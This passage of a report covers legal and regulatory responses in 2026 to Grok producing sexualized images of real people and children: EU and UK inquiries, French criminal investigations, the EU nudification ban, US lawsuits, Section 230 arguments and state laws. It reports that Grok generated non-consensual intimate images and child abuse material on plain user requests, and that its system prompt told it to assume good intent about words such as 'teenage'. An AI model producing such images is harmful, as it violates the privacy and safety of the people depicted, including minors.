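Vergnolle also found that X's reports treated protecting minors mostly as a matter of age checks and children's access to the site. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle contrasts this rating with at least 23,000 such images made with Grok, but that figure is CCDH's rough estimate of sexualized images of children, not a count of illegal ones. The rating looks bad even if the true number is much lower. The Commission had not decided the case when Vergnolle's article appeared on 3 December.

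The Commission has other disputes with X that are easy to confuse with this one. In December 2023 it began investigating X over several matters, including the recommender systems that choose which posts people see. It extended the recommender part of that investigation on the day it opened the Grok case. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaches involving its blue checkmarks and advertising practices. In July 2026 it accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported. The fine and the remedies do not concern Grok's images.

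X is challenging the fine at the EU's General Court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a senior department official, Brett Shumate, accusing the Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X, however, has an Irish company and millions of European users. American officials have also criticized the DSA as online censorship. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens.

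A ruling that the Commission had overstepped its jurisdiction could also weaken the Grok case. The censorship complaint, whatever its merits for political speech, is harder to apply to that case because sexual images of children are illegal throughout the EU. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA here, it has little hope of enforcing it against disinformation or addictive design.

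### Criminal investigations in France and Ireland

French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, calling them "manifestly illegal". Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data extraction. They widened that investigation to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes, and on 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. They also summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and prosecutors said absences would not stop the investigation.

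In May the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), the suspicions now include complicity in distributing child pornography and the creation of sexual deepfakes by Grok. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI, its holding company and X Corp under formal investigation. In French law this identifies them as suspects but does not always lead to a trial. If they fail to appear when summoned, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect. Musk called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025, before it included the deepfake allegations.

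Le Monde, cited by Vergnolle, reported in March that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The theory fits Musk's jokes and boasts in January, but an owner who found the trend funny and was slow to see the harm might have behaved the same way. To prove the motive, prosecutors would need evidence of his intent, such as internal messages.

By 14 January, police in Ireland had opened 200 investigations into suspected child abuse images made with Grok. By 3 March they had 244 investigations into Grok images, about half of them related to child sexual abuse material. X refused to attend an Irish parliamentary committee on regulating online platforms in early February, although Meta, Google and TikTok had agreed to come.

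### Data protection

Regulators could also investigate the images under data-protection law. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, so a company needs a lawful basis to alter it, whether the result shows the person naked or in a bikini. Regulators could therefore examine the most common kind of Grok edit without first showing that the picture was pornographic or criminal.

Italy's data-protection authority warned in January that making such images could seriously violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and might also be a crime. In February Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU privacy regulator for X, opened an inquiry into X's Irish company. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists the GDPR provisions involved, which cover the basic principles for handling personal data, the lawful grounds for using it, the duty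 to build protections into a product from the start, and the duty to assess the impact of risky uses in advance. The last two raise questions similar to those that Ofcom and the European Commission are asking about X's risk assessments.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations into both X and xAI on 3 February. They cover how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they put safeguards in place against harmful altered images. The office can therefore examine the standalone Grok service, which Ofcom said the same day was largely outside the Online Safety Act.

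On 11 June, the Canadian privacy commissioner found that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law through its image generation. None of the European cases had produced a regulator's finding by then. The commissioner did not impose a fine because Canada's federal privacy law for businesses gives the office no power to do so.

### The European ban on nudification tools

The EU also amended its AI Act to ban nudification apps. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, before the scandal, contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In Belgium it became known as the "Grok amendment". The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

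The EU's ban on AI nudification extends beyond tools built for undressing people, so it can also apply to general chatbots that can be used this way, as Grok was. *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) explains that the ban prohibits placing an AI system on the European market for the purpose of making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also prohibits selling one without reasonable safety measures to prevent this. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) says those measures could include ways of detecting abuse. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of annual turnover.

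For adults, the EU ban covers non-consensual images of an identifiable person's intimate body parts or of sexually explicit acts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Many of Grok's bikini pictures may therefore fall outside it. Canadian legislators faced the same problem in April, when they amended a criminal-law bill, C-16, to cover AI-generated and "nearly nude" images. They voted down a broader proposal that would have included transparent swimwear and pictures of people covered in blood or bruises.

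National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the European ban. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so. Belgium had a draft law, but no date had been set for parliament to vote on it.

On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU, according to research for Green members of the Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The only site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law. A first-day count is weak evidence of how well the ban will eventually work. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. The Commission sent formal requests to Apple, Google and Meta asking how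 they were preventing nudification tools from spreading.

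## Lawsuits, American states and Congress (January to December 2026)

In the United States, the dispute over Grok's pictures went mainly to court. People shown in the pictures sued first, and a city and two states followed. A major obstacle for them is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that largely shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. For example, if someone makes a fake nude with another program and uploads it to X, the person it shows can sue whoever made it but usually not X.

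### Section 230 and who made the pictures

Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided. When a user asked Grok to alter a photograph on X, the user supplied a few words, xAI's model produced the new picture, and the @grok account published it. Plaintiffs therefore argue that the picture is the company's own work. The complaint in *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026) makes this argument most clearly, calling Grok "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool". The city also claims that Grok made them "autonomously", which goes too far, since users asked for the edits. But the city may not need that claim, because the law treats anyone even partly responsible for creating content as a provider of that content.

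xAI blames the users. In a statement that Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes at length, it said on 23 November that they had been "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That is hard to square with the public pictures of early January, when, as AI Forensics found, plain requests were enough. It may fit later months better, after xAI had added filters. xAI could also argue that Grok is a neutral tool and that the user's instructions make a picture unlawful. American courts have sometimes protected platforms on such grounds, but usually where users wrote the offending material themselves.

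Plaintiffs can also sue over the company's own conduct, by arguing that it designed a dangerous product or advertised it deceptively. Section 230 is less of an obstacle to a false advertising claim, because the company wrote the advertising.

No known ruling decides whether Section 230 covers pictures that Grok made. In a ruling excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a Texas federal court ruled against a plaintiff who sued X and xAI over intimate images that a user had posted. The plaintiff invoked Section 230's exception for intellectual property, but the court said that a claim about consent to share an intimate image is a privacy claim. The ruling therefore does little to settle the cases below.

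| Plaintiff | Filed | Complaint | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St Clair | 15 January | Sexual images of her, including as a child | Judge refused to delay a move to Texas, July |
| Class action | 23 January | Lack of safeguards | Judge kept the case in California, 28 September |
| Three Tennessee teenagers | 16 March | Abuse images made from pictures of them | Filed |
| City of Baltimore | 24 March | Deceptive and unfair business practices | Filed |
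| Jess Asato, British MP | 3 June | Misuse of private information | Filed |
| Survivor of child sexual abuse | By 3 September | New illegal images made from photographs of her | Filed |
| Oregon and Virginia, separately | 23 November | Misleading consumers about safety | Filed |

### The private suits

St Clair sued xAI for harassment in New York. She said she had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, and that xAI had failed to take them down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). xAI moved the case from state to federal court. The federal judge denied her request for an immediate order against the company but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026).

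The same judge asked why the case should not go to Texas, and the litigation then centred on that question. St Clair asked a federal appeals court to stop the transfer. In July a judge refused to pause the transfer while her petition was pending, holding that she had not shown it was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026).

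Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to bring lawsuits in the federal Northern District of Texas, which does not include the company's headquarters in Bastrop. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* notes that one of the few judges in Fort Worth, which is part of that district, has handled two Musk-related suits and disclosed owning Tesla stock in 2023. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the clause "a form of judge shopping". X did not answer KQED's question about why it chose those courts.

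The same clause was at issue in the class action, which plaintiffs filed in federal court in northern California. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports that they accuse xAI of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to "capitalize on" the demand for humiliating images. By July the case had four plaintiffs, all using pseudonyms. Three are X users who say that Grok altered their photographs in the first five days of January. One of them, from Ohio, counted at least six altered pictures over two days, and another is a man from New Jersey.

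The fourth plaintiff alleges that her father, whom police arrested on charges involving child sexual abuse material, used Grok to sexualize childhood pictures of her. Nobody shared those images on X, and the lawsuit does not describe her as an X user. xAI would therefore have trouble arguing that she accepted X's terms, or that her claim is about something a user posted.

xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to pause the lawsuit during related criminal proceedings and to send it to Texas. It argued that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that when the New Jersey man joined in 2009, the terms did not bind users to later changes. Three judges in the district had already enforced X's Texas clause, but on 28 September Pitts refused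 both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

Grok's own terms had failed a similar test in August, in an unrelated privacy case. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*, another San Jose judge found that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen displayed the terms too inconspicuously to form a contract with the user. Such rulings decide where a case is heard, not whether xAI is liable, but plaintiffs may spend months arguing about venue before a court considers the images.

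The three Tennessee teenagers, who sued in California, say that a Grok user turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse material without their knowledge. They want damages and an immediate order barring Grok from producing such images. *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), a page from their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, alleges that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from the image generator. To prove this, the teenagers would need to show what people at the company knew, as well as what Grok produced.

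In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato sued for misuse of private information over fake sexualized images of her. Section 230 does not apply in British courts.

A survivor of child sexual abuse alleges in a lawsuit that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*). Her suit is partly about Grok's training data. If she can prove that xAI trained Grok on such photographs, the company could not blame users for the training.

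xAI has also gone to court against its users. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. By late November it had brought at least three such federal lawsuits, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) points out in its headline that xAI faces lawsuits over the same problem. These suits may deter some users and support the company's claim that users are responsible. But to accuse someone of making sexualized images of children with Grok, xAI has to accept that Grok made them.

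### State investigations and the attorneys general's letter

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January, calling Grok's role "shocking", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later, he sent xAI a letter ordering it to stop the creation and distribution of non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The letter is not a court order. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) says the company's practices violate the state's civil laws. KQED still described California's case as an investigation when it wrote about the class action at the end of July.

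On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to xAI, after some of them had met its officials. They acknowledged that other AI tools had similar problems but said Grok "merits special attention", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. According to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, they asked how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing the images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. The "Edit image" button lacked such an opt-out.

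### Baltimore, Oregon and Virginia

Baltimore's lawyers told Reuters that the city was the largest to have sued xAI over deepfakes (Insurance Journal, 2026). The court stamp on the complaint is dated 24 March, though some accounts date the suit to the 25th. The city relies on its consumer protection ordinance, which makes a deceptive practice unlawful whether or not it misled anybody. X promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation in its rules, and xAI's policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, while Grok was making such pictures. The companies could answer that a ban does not guarantee compliance, but the city argues that Grok itself broke the rules.

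The complaint has some weak points. It quotes the companies as saying that Spicy mode "does not support uploading photos of real people", but this assurance, one of several it attributes to them, comes from a website that it does not tie to xAI. The city also says that CCDH's estimate of 3 million sexualized images covers the eleven days after Musk's post of 31 December, but the count began two days before the post. These errors do not affect the stronger evidence from the companies' own rules.

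Baltimore also makes an unfairness claim, which does not depend on any promise by the companies. It argues that people could not reasonably avoid the harm because Grok could make pictures of them without their knowledge or participation. The city wants civil penalties, restitution, the companies' profits from the practices and an order to change the product.

Oregon and Virginia also sued under consumer protection laws. Both complaints rely heavily on journalists' investigations, so they add less independent evidence than their length might suggest. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked standard protections, including adequate testing before release, filters for requests and results, and outside evaluations. It also says that nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample (about 30 of 101) were still public at least a week after researchers identified them.

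Virginia's most specific allegation concerns Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gives the model. The state says xAI's published prompt included instructions to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning that someone was underage, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Those words can describe adults, but the instruction is a risky default for a system that makes sexual images. xAI wrote these instructions, so they are direct evidence of its design choices.

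Virginia also calls X's January statements about the new restrictions false or misleading, because people could still make the images in Grok's app and on its website. But X's worldwide promise on 14 January covered only the @grok account, where Reuters later found fewer sexualized images. Virginia's claim may therefore depend on whether ordinary readers would have noticed this limit.

The Virginia Attorney General's *Recent Press Releases* (2026) describes the suit as seeking justice for millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company misled, a much larger group than the people in the pictures. Virginia is asking for $2,500 per willful violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it found a million, it could impose $2.5 billion.

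In its statement the same day, xAI said its software now screens every request before Grok makes an image and checks every result afterward. If accurate, this addresses part of Oregon's complaint about filters, but it does not show what filters existed in January or how well the current ones work.

### What the hotline figures show

Oregon also cites reports to the CyberTipline, the American National Center for Missing & Exploited Children's hotline for suspected online child exploitation. The state alleges that xAI has submitted more than 135,000 reports since 2025, and that fewer than 13,500 of them, or under 10 percent, were initially actionable. The rest lacked information that investigators needed. The low percentage reflects the quality of xAI's reporting more than the amount of abusive material Grok produced.

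Reports from xAI and X together rose 88 percent, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. Oregon treats the rise as evidence that Grok's safeguards were inadequate. More abuse would produce more reports, and Grok's sexualized images surged in January. But companies can report only what they find, so better filters, more moderators or more user complaints would also raise the number, even if the amount of abuse stayed the same. In January there was probably more abuse, and the companies, under pressure to look harder, probably also found a larger share of it.

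The combined total also includes ordinary uploads to X unrelated to Grok. A breakdown by company, and by whether the material was AI-generated, would help separate these explanations. The figures may be more useful as evidence of what the companies knew, since a company that files a report has noticed a suspected problem.

### Minnesota's ban and federal law

Most American deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares an image. In May, Minnesota became the first state to ban nudification technology itself, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI ‘nudification’ tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company accepted the state's interest in stopping the distribution of non-consensual nudes. But xAI argued that the law also bans constitutionally protected images, including those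 made by the person shown or with their consent, and doesn't protect companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse.

xAI also objected that the law's definition of an "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. If xAI is right about that, the law could reach some of the bikini pictures that the European ban may miss. On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, although the US Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

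The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, too late for the January surge, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so most bikini edits fall outside it, and it does not require AI companies to stop their tools from making the images.

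On 13 January, eight senators wrote to X and other AI companies for information about non-consensual "bikini" and "non-nude" images, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026). The same month, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible in federal court. The bill then needed approval from the House of Representatives, where an earlier version had died after passing the Senate in 2024.
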